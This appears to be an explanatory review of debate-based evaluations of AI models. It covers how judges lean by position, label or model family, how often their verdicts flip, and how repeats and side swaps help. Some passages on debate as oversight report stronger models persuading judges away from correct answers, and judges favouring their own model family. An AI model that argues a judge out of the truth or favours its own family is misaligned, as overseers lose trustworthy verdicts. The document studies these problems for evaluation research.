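# Fair and auditable debate evaluations of AI models, and the evidence needed to call a judge biased

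## What is a debate-based evaluation, and what would make one fair?

A debate-based evaluation is a test in which two AI models argue opposite sides of a question and a judge, usually a third model, reads the exchange and names a winner. Researchers like the format because fixed question sets end up in training data, so a high score may only reflect memorisation, and human graders are slow and expensive. A debate on an open question has no answer key to memorise. But the score depends on the judge's decisions, so it also reflects any quirks in how the judge decides.

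Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban (2024), in *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates*, ran debates of about the simplest kind. Each debate has a motion, such as "Can alternative energy effectively replace fossil fuels?" The organisers assign one model to argue yes and the other to argue no. If the yes debater goes first, it opens with its case, and the no debater then attacks those arguments and adds its own evidence. Both see everything said so far. After four rounds the second speaker closes. The judge, GPT-4 in most of these experiments, then receives the whole transcript with instructions to weigh criteria such as clarity, factual support, rebuttal, consistency and persuasiveness. It scores both debaters and gives its verdict by naming a winner.

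Before this debate began, someone chose who would argue yes, who would speak first and which model would judge. Much of what follows is about whether different choices would have changed the winner.

### Three uses of debate

To rank nine models, Moniri and colleagues had them debate each other on 25 motions. The resulting order was close to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' replies; the two rankings disagreed on only about one pair of models in twelve. Humans can also judge the debates. *This House Debates AI* reports 100 Oxford-style debates between Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced human debaters, with five human raters for each debate; the model won 51.2%. When debates are used for ranking, a correct verdict names whoever debated better. No fact outside the transcript can confirm that verdict, and a debater assigned the worse side of the motion can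 still deserve to win. Moniri and colleagues concede that a weak judge will reward the model that is best at convincing it, which may not be the model with the better facts.

The older use of debate is oversight, which means supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements until a human decides who won. The human's instruction might be "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." One agent's gain is the other's loss. In their example, the question is where to go on vacation, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers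 that expedited service takes two weeks. The human sees only one line of argument, but if both agents are strong enough, it is evidence about all the other possible lines.

Debate-based evaluation rests on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical question, and their first test of it was small. Two agents argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing six pixels in total to a classifier that saw nothing else, and the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. In oversight, a verdict is correct if it picks the true answer, however well the other side argued. The most convincing answer may not be the most accurate, and *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) tries to work out when the two coincide.

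Irving and colleagues let the agents choose their answers. Later experimenters often did not. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) the researchers assigned the answers, and Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave one debater a true statement and the other a false one, so somebody always had to defend a falsehood. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, went back the other way. One model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a critic decides for itself whether to agree. The judge's verdict is then a label, right or wrong, on the proposed solution, and both debaters can win. (None of this is the "multi-agent debate" in which several models talk a problem over and take a majority vote. That has no judge.)

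Evaluators can also use debate to compare answers that other models have already written. *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024) starts with two answers to the same prompt. Advocates defend each answer as persuasively as they can, and a moderator scores the defences. A panel of jurors with assigned personas, such as a retired ethics professor, then reads the anonymised transcript and votes. The majority decides, so the jurors are the judge. A verdict is correct if it matches the preference of human raters. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation tasks, the two versions of the method were correct 85.1% and 86.3% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a single GPT-4-Turbo judge without a debate. The method does not evaluate the advocates' skill, and a brilliant defence of the worse answer can mislead the jurors.

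Whether a verdict is right depends on the purpose of the evaluation. If the judge picks a debater who argued superbly for a false claim, a ranking of debating skill has worked as intended, but an oversight protocol has failed. An evaluation that does not state its purpose cannot have a biased judge, because there is no standard for what the judge should have done.

### Stability, fairness and auditability

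An evaluation is stable if repeating it gives the same result. It is fair if it treats the debaters alike, meaning that swapping anything that should not matter, such as who speaks first, what label a debater carries or which company built it, does not change any debater's chance of winning. It is auditable if an outsider with the records can trace how transcripts became verdicts and verdicts became a score. People tend to confuse these properties, but having one does not guarantee the others.

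A judge can be very consistent and still plainly unfair. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models on pairs of written answers, not debates. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, gave almost perfectly consistent verdicts when asked again (above 0.95 on a scale with a maximum of 1). Yet on MT-Bench, the share of its verdicts that favored the first answer was 19 percentage points away from an even split. Norman and colleagues point out that a judge that always picked the first answer would get a perfect score for consistency.

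A judge that decides by coin flip has the opposite fault. It treats both debaters alike, but it may pick a different winner if it judges the same debate again. A judge can therefore be fair in this sense without being good at judging.

One debate experiment in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) was not auditable because the software kept only the verdicts and discarded the raw replies. Two judge models debated which of two written answers was better. When the small Qwen3-1.7B debated the stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 0.317 between the first round and the final decision. But the software recorded a vote for answer A whenever it could not read a first-round reply, so some of the gain may come from replacing these default votes rather than from a model changing its mind. Yang and colleagues say that finding out how much would require rerunning the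 experiment, and they do not credit the gain to the debate.

### Sixty verdicts out of a hundred

Suppose a judge reads 100 debates between the same two debaters, X and Y, each on a different motion, and picks X 60 times. This is a lean, meaning that the verdicts go to one party more often than the other, for whatever reason. It may be noise, since a judge who tossed a fair coin for each debate would pick one debater or the other at least 60 times about 5.7% of the time. If the judge picked X 600 times out of 1,000, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation, but the lean still wouldn't establish bias, because X may be the better debater.

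NIST's *TN 1297* (1994), a guide to measurement uncertainty from the US standards institute, defines random error as the difference between one result and the average of infinitely many measurements under the same conditions. Systematic error is the difference between that average and the true value of what is being measured. Suppose X deserved to win 52 of the debates, the judge gives it 58 on average, and it won 60 in this batch. Then two of the extra wins are random error and six are systematic error. Those six are bias if something that should not affect the verdict produced them. An evaluator sees only the 60. Averaging repeated measurements would bring the estimate closer to 58, but finding the 52 requires a measure of quality that does not depend on the judge.

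If all 100 verdicts came from the judge reading a single transcript repeatedly, a 60–40 split shows that the judge can hardly decide about that transcript, and it shows very little about X. The share of repeats that go against the majority is the flip rate, here 40%. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to compare 29 pairs of written answers 50 times each and found an average flip rate of 13.6%. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so part of that rate may come from answer order rather than noise.

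Apart from chance and a better X, there are several things that could produce a real lean:

- X drew the easier side more often. Moniri and colleagues hold two debates per motion partly because the sides may not be equally hard to argue.
- X spoke in a favoured slot. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write each round at the same time because an earlier debate study had found that judges can favour the second speaker. With written answers, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found most model judges favouring the first. The direction evidently doesn't carry over from one setting to the other.
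- X's style appealed to the judge. Length was the early worry, and the 2023 study could fool every judge it tried, GPT-4 least, with padded lists. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict in their 21 judges, again on written answers.
- The judge already agreed with X's side. In one of Carro and colleagues' experiments GPT-5.2 picked the true statement 84.85% of the time before it had read any debate, and 90.40% afterwards. Most of those correct verdicts were available without the debaters.
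- X comes from the judge's own model family. The 2023 study had too little data to say whether judges favour their own answers. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), also on written answers, counts only the favour a judge shows a related model beyond what humans and unrelated judges show it, and finds some for most of the pairs tested.

Which of these count as biases depends on what the evaluation is for. An easier side is an unfair advantage when debates are used to rank models, but in oversight, a judge who leans towards a side that is easier because it is true is judging correctly. Moniri and colleagues tell their judge to reward clarity as a debating skill, but clarity is a distraction when the judge has to decide which of two statements is true. Family favouritism is hard to defend under any of the three uses.

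### Four ways to do it again

"We ran it again" can mean four different things, and each is informative about a different cause.

| | What stays the same | What changes | What a new winner may point to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Judge, transcript, labels, order | Nothing | Noise in the judge |
| Presentation swap | Judge and both texts | Labels or positions | The pull of a label or position |
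| Side swap | Judge, debaters, motion | Who argues which side, hence the transcript | An easier side |
| Rerun | Judge, debaters, motion, sides | The speeches, written afresh | Luck in the debaters' writing |

The last column uses "may" because if a judge flips on 14% of plain repeats, some winners will change after a presentation swap even when position has no effect on its verdicts. To know how many changes remain beyond that variation, one needs repeats in both arrangements. NIST's guide similarly requires anyone who claims that a result holds up under changed conditions to specify which conditions changed.

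A presentation swap is easy with two written answers but awkward with a debate. When debaters take turns, the second speaker's rebuttal refers to what came before and would make no sense if moved to the front, so only the labels can be swapped. Simultaneous speeches avoid this problem, and Carro and colleagues swapped the order of the arguments within each round to turn 100 pairs of statements into 200 debates.

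The reversal rate, the count of changed winners, measures how consistent a judge is, but not whether it favors one position. Suppose the winner changes in 20 of 100 pairs. If the judge chose the first position both times in ten of those pairs and the second position both times in the other ten, it is inconsistent but has no overall preference. If it chose the first position both times in all 20, it has an overall preference for the first position. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) distinguishes these two properties as "position consistency" and "preference fairness".

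In Moniri and colleagues' design, debaters swap sides and speaking order together, so the pair of debates balances both advantages without showing which one mattered. A model wins a motion only if it wins both debates, which can leave many motions undecided. When Llama-2-70b met the much smaller Llama-2-7b, it won nine motions and lost none, but 16 were undecided. The swap cancels a judge's preference for one side or speaking slot, but not its preference for one debater. A judge that favours GPT models, for example, will favour them whichever side they argue. Moniri and colleagues are therefore only partly right when they say that, because of this symmetry, the judge cannot bias the game.

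### From wins to ratings

With more than two debaters, evaluators often turn wins and losses into a strength score for each. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each debater gets a rating $r$, and the chance that X beats Y depends only on the gap:

$$P(X \text{ beats } Y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_X - r_Y)}}$$

Equal ratings give each model a 50% chance of winning. If X wins 60 of 100 debates against Y, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the rating gap is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.405. Suppose Y wins 70 of 100 against Z, a gap of 0.847. Adding the gaps puts X 1.253 above Z, and the formula predicts that X will beat Z about 78% of the time, even though they have never debated each other. The rating model is therefore useful when there are too many pairs to run. But it assumes that strength can be measured on a single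 scale, so no set of ratings will fit all three results if Z regularly beats X.

The model also counts every win equally, whatever caused it. If X and Y are equally good, and the judge's preference for X's family produced all ten of the extra wins, the fitted gap is still 0.405.

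## How do existing debate evaluations work, and what does each control?

A Bradley-Terry rating doesn't distinguish a debater the judge favours from one that argues better, so evaluators have to deal with favouritism when they set up the debates. Four automated evaluations do this in different ways. Moniri and colleagues use one judge and swap the debaters' sides. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (Cao and Zhao, 2025) builds debates from exam questions. Lech Mazur's *LLM Debate Benchmark* (2026) adds a panel of judges from several model families. In D3, by Harrasse and colleagues, advocates argue over answers that other models wrote.

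### Setting up the debate

Moniri and colleagues' motions are open questions. Cao and Zhao instead take a question and its official answer from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and delete the wrong options. One debater, Pro, receives the official answer and defends it. The other, Con, receives the same answer with a message that the system has rejected it, and must propose and defend an alternative. After at least two rounds, the judge replies "positive", "negative" or "continue". If neither has won after five rounds, Pro wins. The two models then debate the same question in opposite roles.

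Eleven models debated each other in both roles on 50 questions, for a total of 5,500 debates, with each model taking part in 1,000. GPT-4o was both the judge and one of the eleven debaters. It was not told which answer was official, and was instructed to pick the stronger case without working out the correct answer. The blinding is incomplete because Pro, the side defending the official answer, is always labelled "positive", so a judge biased towards that word would also favour official answers.

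In Mazur's benchmark, two models debate a motion over ten turns, then debate it again with the sides exchanged. The intended panel has three judges from three different model families, and it excludes the debaters' own families when feasible. Under this cross-family judging, neither a Claude nor a GPT model should judge a debate between Claude and GPT. The judges may call a tie, and they also give a margin for how clearly one side won. The June 2026 snapshot covers 1,569 rated matchups.

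The qualifier "when feasible" matters because the panel changes with the debaters. Two models can therefore get different scores partly because different judges read their debates. The worked examples also list two judges where the design calls for three, and a panel of two has no majority when the judges disagree.

D3 has two versions. In the shorter one, three advocates per answer write defences in parallel, a model merges each set into a single defence, and the moderator scores the two results once. In the longer one, a single advocate per answer argues for up to five rounds, using the moderator's feedback to improve. The debate stops early if the scores settle or the token budget runs out, and 58% of debates end by round two. In both versions, the moderator's scores break any tie among the five jurors. GPT-4-Turbo plays every role in the main experiments, so neither answer gets a more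 skilful advocate. The other designs lack this control, which wouldn't suit their aims.

### What a side swap cancels

Moniri and colleagues also had each model debate itself. In one of these tests, reported in the appendix, Llama-2-7b argued both sides of 25 motions, with two debates on each. Swapping the debaters changed nothing because they were the same model, so the second debate was in effect a rerun of the first with new speeches. The same side won both debates on 24 of the 25 motions.

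Speaking order can't be the whole explanation. Side 1 always opened, yet it won both debates on 14 motions and lost both on 10, including "Is there really a Santa Claus?" When the debaters were equal, the outcome evidently depended on the motion, either because one side had better arguments available or because GPT-4, the judge, already favored that side's position.

A side swap keeps an advantage like this from deciding the ranking, but it can also make a broken judge look fair. Cao and Zhao ran a smaller tournament with four debaters under seven judges, and one of the judges, Mistral 7B, consistently failed to write its verdict in the required format. The software counted each unreadable verdict as a win for Pro. Every debater was Pro in half of its 300 debates, so the four finished with 150, 151, 150 and 149 wins. Someone who saw only these totals could have concluded that the debaters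 were equally good and the judge was neutral. Cao and Zhao noticed the problem and concluded that Mistral 7B cannot yet judge.

Mazur's snapshot gives a "presented-side margin bias" of 0.156, which means that the judges' margins lean by 0.156, on the benchmark's own margin scale, towards one of the two sides as the judges see them. This figure does not by itself show that the judges are biased. The lean could come from a label or a position, which should not affect the verdict, or from motions worded so that one side is easier to defend.

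If the lean is the same size in both debates, a side swap removes it from the comparison of debaters. Suppose X is better than Y by a margin of $q$ and the lean is $b$. X's margin is $q + b$ when it has the favoured side and $q - b$ when it doesn't, and the average is

$$\frac{(q+b)+(q-b)}{2} = q.$$

A lean of 0.156 does not necessarily distort the ranking. A small average lean can also hide large effects of side on individual motions. In the Llama-2-7b self-debates, 14 motions went one way and 10 the other, so the effects nearly canceled in the average, even though the side decided the winner on almost every motion.

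A presentation swap would help show how much of the lean comes from labels or positions. Mazur doesn't report one for the debates, but has run one on pairs of stories. In a thread about that test, @LechMazur (2026) gives 20% as the lowest reversal rate of any judge, for Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro, which had only 55% coverage because it left many cases unresolved. In one worked example, GPT-5.4 picked whichever story came first. Comparing two stories is a different task from judging a ten-turn debate, so the 20% doesn't apply to debates, but it is a good reason to run the test on them, at least with exchanged labels.

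### One judge, several judges, or a panel

GPT-4 was both the judge and the winner of the tournament run by Moniri and colleagues. To see whether the choice of judge mattered, they repeated Llama-2-13b's debates using Llama-3-70b as the judge. GPT-4 beat Llama-2-13b by 21 motions to none, compared with 24 to none before, so its win over that opponent didn't depend on judging itself. Seven of the eight opponents got the same overall result under both judges. The exception was Mixtral, which beat Llama-2-13b by five motions to none under GPT-4 but lost by four to eight under Llama-3-70b. One reversal in eight is too little evidence to conclude that the Llama judge favoured its own model family, although it looks suspicious that the reversal helped a Llama debater.

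Cao and Zhao ran a broader comparison, with seven judges. Every judge except Mistral 7B ranked the four debaters in the same order: Mistral Large, GPT-4o mini, Mixtral 8×7B, Mistral 7B. The judges that agreed included a version of Llama 3.1 8B that Cao and Zhao had trained on the exam questions.

The win totals make this agreement less impressive. Under GPT-4o mini, the top debater won 233 debates and the bottom one 61, but under Llama 3.1 8B the same two won 167 and 127. The trained version put the top two only two wins apart out of 600 debates, 169 to 167, so their order could easily have been reversed. The judges also may not have read the same transcripts, because these were separate tournaments and a judge that replies "continue" makes the debate longer. Part of the difference between two judges' totals may therefore come from differences in the debates.

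D3's five jurors have different personas, but they are all the same model. Harrasse and colleagues tested on MT-Bench what the extra jurors and the personas contribute:

| Jurors | Agreement with human preference | Same verdict after swapping the answers |
|---|---|---|
| One, no persona | 72.5% | 81.7% |
| One, with persona | 74.8% | 83.2% |
| Five, no personas | 81.3% | 90.1% |
| Five, with personas | 85.1% | 94.8% |

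Most of the improvement came with five jurors without personas, which amounts to asking one judge about the same transcript five times. The choice of personas made little difference. Ten random sets of five, drawn from a pool of 50, averaged 85.9%, close to the chosen set's 86.1% in the same test.

The debate's own contribution is harder to determine because no row removes the debate and keeps the jury. The 72.5% in the top row matches the accuracy that Harrasse and colleagues report for GPT-4-Turbo judging alone, with no debate. If both figures come from the same run, the increase from one juror to five also includes whatever the debate added. If they come from separate runs, reading the debate did not improve a single juror's accuracy.

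The D3 paper also defines a measure of family favouritism, the share of cases in which the judge prefers an answer from its own model family although humans preferred the other. The paper claims that D3 is robust to this favouritism but gives no figure for it.

### What agreement on Mazur's panels means

Mazur's judges agree on the result 58% of the time when ties count as a verdict, and 85% of the time without ties. If the 85% covers only comparisons in which neither judge called a tie, those comparisons make up at most 68% of the total, since 85% of any larger share would exceed the overall 58%. At least one judge therefore called a tie in at least 32% of comparisons. The judges name opposite winners in at most about 10% of all comparisons. In the rest of the 42% where they disagree, one judge picks a winner and the other calls a tie.

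Judges on these panels seldom contradict each other outright, though they often disagree about whether a debate was close. The 85% figure somewhat overstates their agreement because it leaves out debates that at least one judge found too close to call, which are probably the hard ones.

The rate at which judges agree doesn't show why they differ. Two judges who share the same view of every debate, but each depart from it at random 8% of the time, would agree on about 85% of debates. Two perfectly consistent judges whose preferences differ on 15% of debates would also agree on 85%. Asking each judge about the same transcripts again would distinguish the two cases, because only the inconsistent judges would change their verdicts. High agreement also doesn't rule out bias, since judges who all reward confident prose will agree with each other.

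Judges agree less about the margin of victory than about who won. The correlation between different judges' margins is 0.43, so one judge's margins account for less than a fifth of the variation in another's (0.43² ≈ 0.18). If one judge says a debater won by a lot, that is weak evidence that another judge would say the same.

Averaging over a panel helps. If every pair of judges correlates at $r = 0.43$, the Spearman-Brown formula, a standard result from the theory of testing, predicts how well the average of three judges would correlate with the average of three others like them:

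$$r_3 = \frac{3r}{1+2r} = \frac{1.29}{1.86} \approx 0.69.$$

That is a clear improvement on one judge and the best argument for Mazur's design over a single-judge tournament. A panel of two, as in the worked examples, would reach about 0.60. But the formula counts whatever the judges have in common as signal, including shared mistakes, which averaging does not remove.

### Checking the results against something else

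These agreement figures only compare judges with one another. Moniri and colleagues also compared results with an outside standard, the Chatbot Arena ranking, but their models ranged from Vicuna-7b to GPT-4, so much of that ranking was easy to reproduce. Three student volunteers also judged the 50 debates between Llama-2-13b and Llama-2-70b, which are closer in ability, and agreed with GPT-4 on 43, 41 and 38 of them.

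Moniri and colleagues print the verdict for each motion, so an outsider can recount the results and find discrepancies that would otherwise be hidden. Llama-2-7b beats Vicuna-7b on 11 motions in the detailed record but on nine in the summary table. Two of the 11 combine a win with a tied debate, which their stated rule wouldn't count, yet the summary counts such a combination elsewhere. The discrepancy doesn't change which model beat the other.

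Cao and Zhao use an answer key, and have one model defend the official answer against another. The debate ranking mostly follows exam accuracy, with most models moving by one or two places. DeepSeek V3 comes first with 759 wins, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on the exam. GPT-4o, the judge, ranks fifth after coming third on the exam, so it didn't obviously favour itself. But when Mistral 7B defended the official answer against DeepSeek V3, it won only 10% of the time, which means the stronger model talked the judge out of the official answer in about 45 of 50 debates. Cao and Zhao count this as a success because the method told a strong model from a weak one, but the same result would be alarming if debate were used for oversight.

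Cao and Zhao also tested whether debates can expose memorisation. Training Llama 3.1 8B on the test questions raised its exam accuracy from 50% to 82%, but the trained model won only 46 of 100 debates against the untrained one. The large gain on the exam therefore brought no visible gain in debate. Cao and Zhao say the model got worse, but the result is too weak to show that, since a fair coin would produce 46 or fewer heads in 100 tosses about 24% of the time. The trained model's reported win rate when questioning DeepSeek V3's answers was also lower, at 6% compared with 12% before training, but this is a difference of only three wins against six.

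A second tournament used all 448 questions of GPQA, a graduate-level science exam, and five models. Its ranking had no loops in which X beat Y, Y beat Z and Z beat X. The judge, Llama 4 Scout, was again one of the debaters, and this time it came first, winning between 78% and 87% of its debates against each opponent. It was probably the strongest of the five, but the tournament had no second judge to confirm this.

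Cao and Zhao prefer TrueSkill, a rating system that also tracks how uncertain each rating is, to Bradley-Terry ratings because adding one new model raised DeepSeek V3's Bradley-Terry rating from 1963 to 1981. This is a weak objection, since all eleven ratings rose by 18 to 28 points and only the gaps between ratings matter. After the new model was added, DeepSeek V3's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet shrank by about 6% under Bradley-Terry and about 11% under TrueSkill.

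Harrasse and colleagues compare verdicts with human preferences item by item, which is a more direct check than comparing rankings. D3's gains over a single judge depend heavily on the model. With Llama-3-70B in every role, the cheaper version of D3 reached 73.9% agreement on 100 questions, compared with 68.3% for a single judge. ChatEval, an earlier method in which judges with personas discuss the answers, reached 73.1%, which is less than one question below D3.

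Human raters are an imperfect standard too. In *This House Debates AI*, the raters of each anonymised six-turn debate also scored 11 qualities from 0 to 100. Llama 3.1 405B placed sixth among 21 debaters by average score. It generally beat the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but only matched them on most qualities of substance, such as evidence and originality. When asked for its main reason, Moniri and colleagues' GPT-4 judge most often cited clarity and coherence. A judge that decides largely on qualities like these may rank models higher than people who care about substance would.

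The model's 51.2% win rate can't be a share of 100 debates, so it is presumably 256 of the 500 ratings. Five ratings of one debate provide less evidence than ratings of five separate debates, and the result is compatible with either the model or the humans being somewhat better. Raters' views also tended to move towards the side they had picked as the winner, which would happen if the debate was good but also if raters became attached to their verdicts.

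### The controls side by side

The automated designs are strongest on side swaps and weakest on repeats. Repeats are the easiest control to add because they need no new debates. For Mazur's benchmark, "no figure" means the June 2026 agreement statistics don't include one.

| Control | Moniri and colleagues | Cao and Zhao | Mazur's benchmark | D3 (Harrasse and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side swap | Yes, together with speaking order | Yes, Pro and Con | Yes | Not needed; one model argues for both answers |
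| Presentation swap | None | None | None reported for debates | Yes, order of the answers |
| Repeats | None | None | No figure | In effect, five jurors without personas |
| Reruns | Only in self-debates | Only with a different judge | No figure | None reported separately |
| Several judge families | Second judge for one model's debates | Seven judges from three families, for four debaters | Three per panel by design, avoiding the debaters' families when feasible | One model at a time |
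| Ground truth or outside standard | Chatbot Arena and three student readers | Official exam answers, though the judge rules on argument | No figure | Human preferences |
| Published transcripts | Prompts and verdicts by motion | Code, with a planned release of all 5,500 debates | Worked examples | Code and prompts |

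## How many times must a verdict be repeated before it is stable?

The number of repeats needed depends on what has to be stable. Three repeats are plenty for the verdict on a single debate if the judge picks the same winner nine times in ten, but even 50 can be too few if the judge is nearly undecided. Much of the noise cancels out in a debater's score over a hundred motions, so running more debates may be better than repeating each verdict more times. Nearly all the measurements come from judges comparing written answers, so they are only a rough guide to debates, which are longer and may be harder to judge.

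### How often a verdict changes

Yagubyan found an average flip rate of 13.6% for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, but the rate differed between easy and hard items. Over 50 trials, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict every time on 11 of the 29 answer pairs, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 14. But each judge also had eight pairs with flip rates above 20%. The highest was 56%, on a pair where the most common verdict was a tie, in 44% of the trials. A rate above 50% is possible only because the judge could call a tie.

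The unstable pairs were mostly coding, writing and reasoning tasks, though not always the same ones for both judges. On one maths problem, GPT-4o-mini had a flip rate of 46%, while GPT-4.1-mini never changed its verdict. Yagubyan chose answers that were close in quality (scored separately, the two sets averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10), so the 13.6% applies to close contests.

These trials ran at temperature 1, the default. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely one. With ten trials per pair at temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini's average flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8%. GPT-4.1-mini's fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%, and one pair still had a flip rate of 50%.

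*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) proposes, but does not test, an explanation for why temperature zero doesn't remove the noise. A provider processes many requests together, and how it groups them affects the rounding errors in the arithmetic. A tiny difference can change one word of the judge's reasoning, which may change everything after it.

Ayyagari had four judges compare ten models' answers with a fixed reference answer, repeating each comparison ten times at temperature zero. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, two runs of the same judge disagreed on 0.13% of comparisons for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.94% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.16% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet's rate reached 9.71% on another set of prompts. Ayyagari calls this disagreement between pairs of runs a flip rate, but it is higher than the rate at which a judge goes against its own majority verdict. If a judge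 goes against its majority 10% of the time, two runs will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Gemini's 4.94% therefore corresponds to going against the majority only 3 or 4% of the time.

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, found much more instability, also at temperature zero. GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 prompts, reading each pair in both orders, and Yorke averaged the two verdicts. When the same setup ran again, the result changed between a win, a tie and a loss on 21.2% of prompts. This test is stricter than checking whether the winner reversed, because it also counts a win that becomes a tie. Most of the instability was in close calls. Among prompts where the judge had been exactly neutral in a separate run, about 43% changed, compared with about 5% of those where it had shown one of the two strongest levels of preference.

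Yorke made the verdicts steadier by asking for them without any reasoning. Disagreement between runs was 18–21% in the setups where the judge reasoned first and 2–7% in those where it did not. But with the standard criteria, dropping the reasoning (along with some other instructions) also raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%, so the steadier verdicts were not obviously better.

Other results are more reassuring. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had a judge compare 800 answer pairs 20 times each, and very few of the 16,000 verdicts differed from the most common verdict for that pair. Newer models still differ in consistency. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three judges each scored 15 items from a Thai bar exam three times at temperature zero. Claude 4.6 Opus gave practically identical scores each time, Gemini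 3.1 Pro varied a little, and GPT-5.4 Pro varied more. Evaluators therefore have to measure their own judge's noise instead of relying on a figure from another judge.

A repeat must also be a new judgment. Some systems store a response and return it when the same request is repeated, which makes the judge look more stable than it is. Norman and colleagues turned this caching off for their repeats. Ayyagari did not rule out partial caching, and so treats the measured rates of instability as a lower bound.

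### What a majority vote recovers

Suppose a judge picks X with probability $p$ each time it reads a certain transcript, where $p$ is more than one half. If the judge never calls a tie and the repeats are independent, the chance that a majority of $K$ repeats picks X is

$$P(\text{majority for X}) = \sum_{k=(K+1)/2}^{K} \binom{K}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{K-k}$$

for odd $K$. Each term is the chance of exactly $k$ votes for X, and the sum covers every count that gives X a majority.

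| Judgments of the transcript | $p = 0.9$ | $p = 0.75$ | $p = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 75.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 84.4% | 64.8% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 89.6% | 68.3% |
| 11 | over 99.9% | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| 51 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 92.6% |

If a judge gives its usual verdict on a debate 60% of the time ($p = 0.6$), it takes 67 judgments to recover that verdict 95% of the time. Running that many is rarely worthwhile, because the 60–40 split is more informative than which debater comes out slightly ahead.

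Yagubyan instead estimated the number of repeats needed from the data, by drawing smaller batches from the 50 trials and checking how often the batch majority matched the full majority. One trial matched 86.6% of the time, three trials about 90%, and 11 trials 95%. The advice to use about 11 repeats comes from this result, but the number depends on the mix of pairs. If every pair had the average flip rate of 13.6%, three repeats would be enough to reach 95% under the formula. The other eight are needed because some pairs are much less stable than the average.

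For the 14 stable pairs, three trials were enough for 95%. For the 15 unstable pairs, 15 trials reached only 90%, and 50 trials still fell short of 95%. Yagubyan presumably drew the trials with replacement, since a batch of 50 drawn without replacement would be the full set and would always match. The estimate comes from two small models at temperature 1, so a steadier judge at temperature zero should need fewer repeats on most items.

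It makes sense to repeat ambiguous verdicts more often than clear ones. Five judgments of the same transcript will be unanimous 59% of the time if $p = 0.9$, but only 24% if $p = 0.75$ and 9% if $p = 0.6$. An evaluator can therefore run the judge five times on every debate and add more runs only where the verdicts are mixed. Yagubyan similarly recommends 5 to 10 trials for every case and 20 to 50 for the ambiguous ones. Ayyagari asks for at least five runs per judge.

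### Why repeats leave bias in place

A majority vote recovers the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong. Suppose X and Y argue equally well, but the judge picks X 60% of the time because X speaks first. With one judgment per debate, X wins 60% of debates. With a majority vote over 11 judgments, X wins 75%, and with 51 judgments, more than 92%, so the extra repeats amplify the bias. If the evaluator instead records the share of votes for X, X's average score stays at 60% however many repeats there are. That score is still biased, but repeating the judgment doesn't increase the bias.

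Norman and colleagues found other judges that, like Qwen 3 8B, were consistent but biased. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges. For 16 of the judges, they measured both test-retest reliability, which is a judge's agreement with itself over three to five runs, and position bias, which is how far the first answer's share of wins is from one half. They showed each pair of answers in both orders, so any real difference in quality cancels out of the position bias measure.

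Two of the 16 judges had reliability above 0.95 and position bias above 0.10: Qwen 3 8B (reliability 0.992, bias 0.192) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (reliability 0.988, bias 0.125). Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly as reliable, at 0.977, but its position bias was only 0.038.

Yagubyan's own bias figure shows how hard it can be to tell why a judge favours one side. GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict was "A" on 21 of the 29 pairs (72%), which Yagubyan reports as a preference for the first answer shown. But GPT-4o-mini had also written response A, while GPT-4o had written response B, and Yagubyan concedes that the judge may have been favouring its own answers.

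The paper uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for GPT-4o-mini's answer, and the second meaning fits the data better. The order was random in each trial, yet the judge chose A in all 50 trials on ten pairs and B in all 50 on another. If A meant "first", the judge would have ignored the content of those pairs, always choosing the first answer on ten of them and the second on the other. More likely, it preferred the same answer wherever it appeared, in which case the 72% does not measure position bias.

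Repeats also don't reveal the effect of anything that stays fixed, such as the judge's instructions. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes this point about the wording of a scoring prompt, since repeating the same prompt measures only the noise in the model's sampling. When Yagubyan gave the judges a second prompt with the same meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases, even though each majority came from 20 trials. At a flip rate near one half, some of these changes could be noise, but a judge's usual verdict evidently depends on how the prompt is worded.

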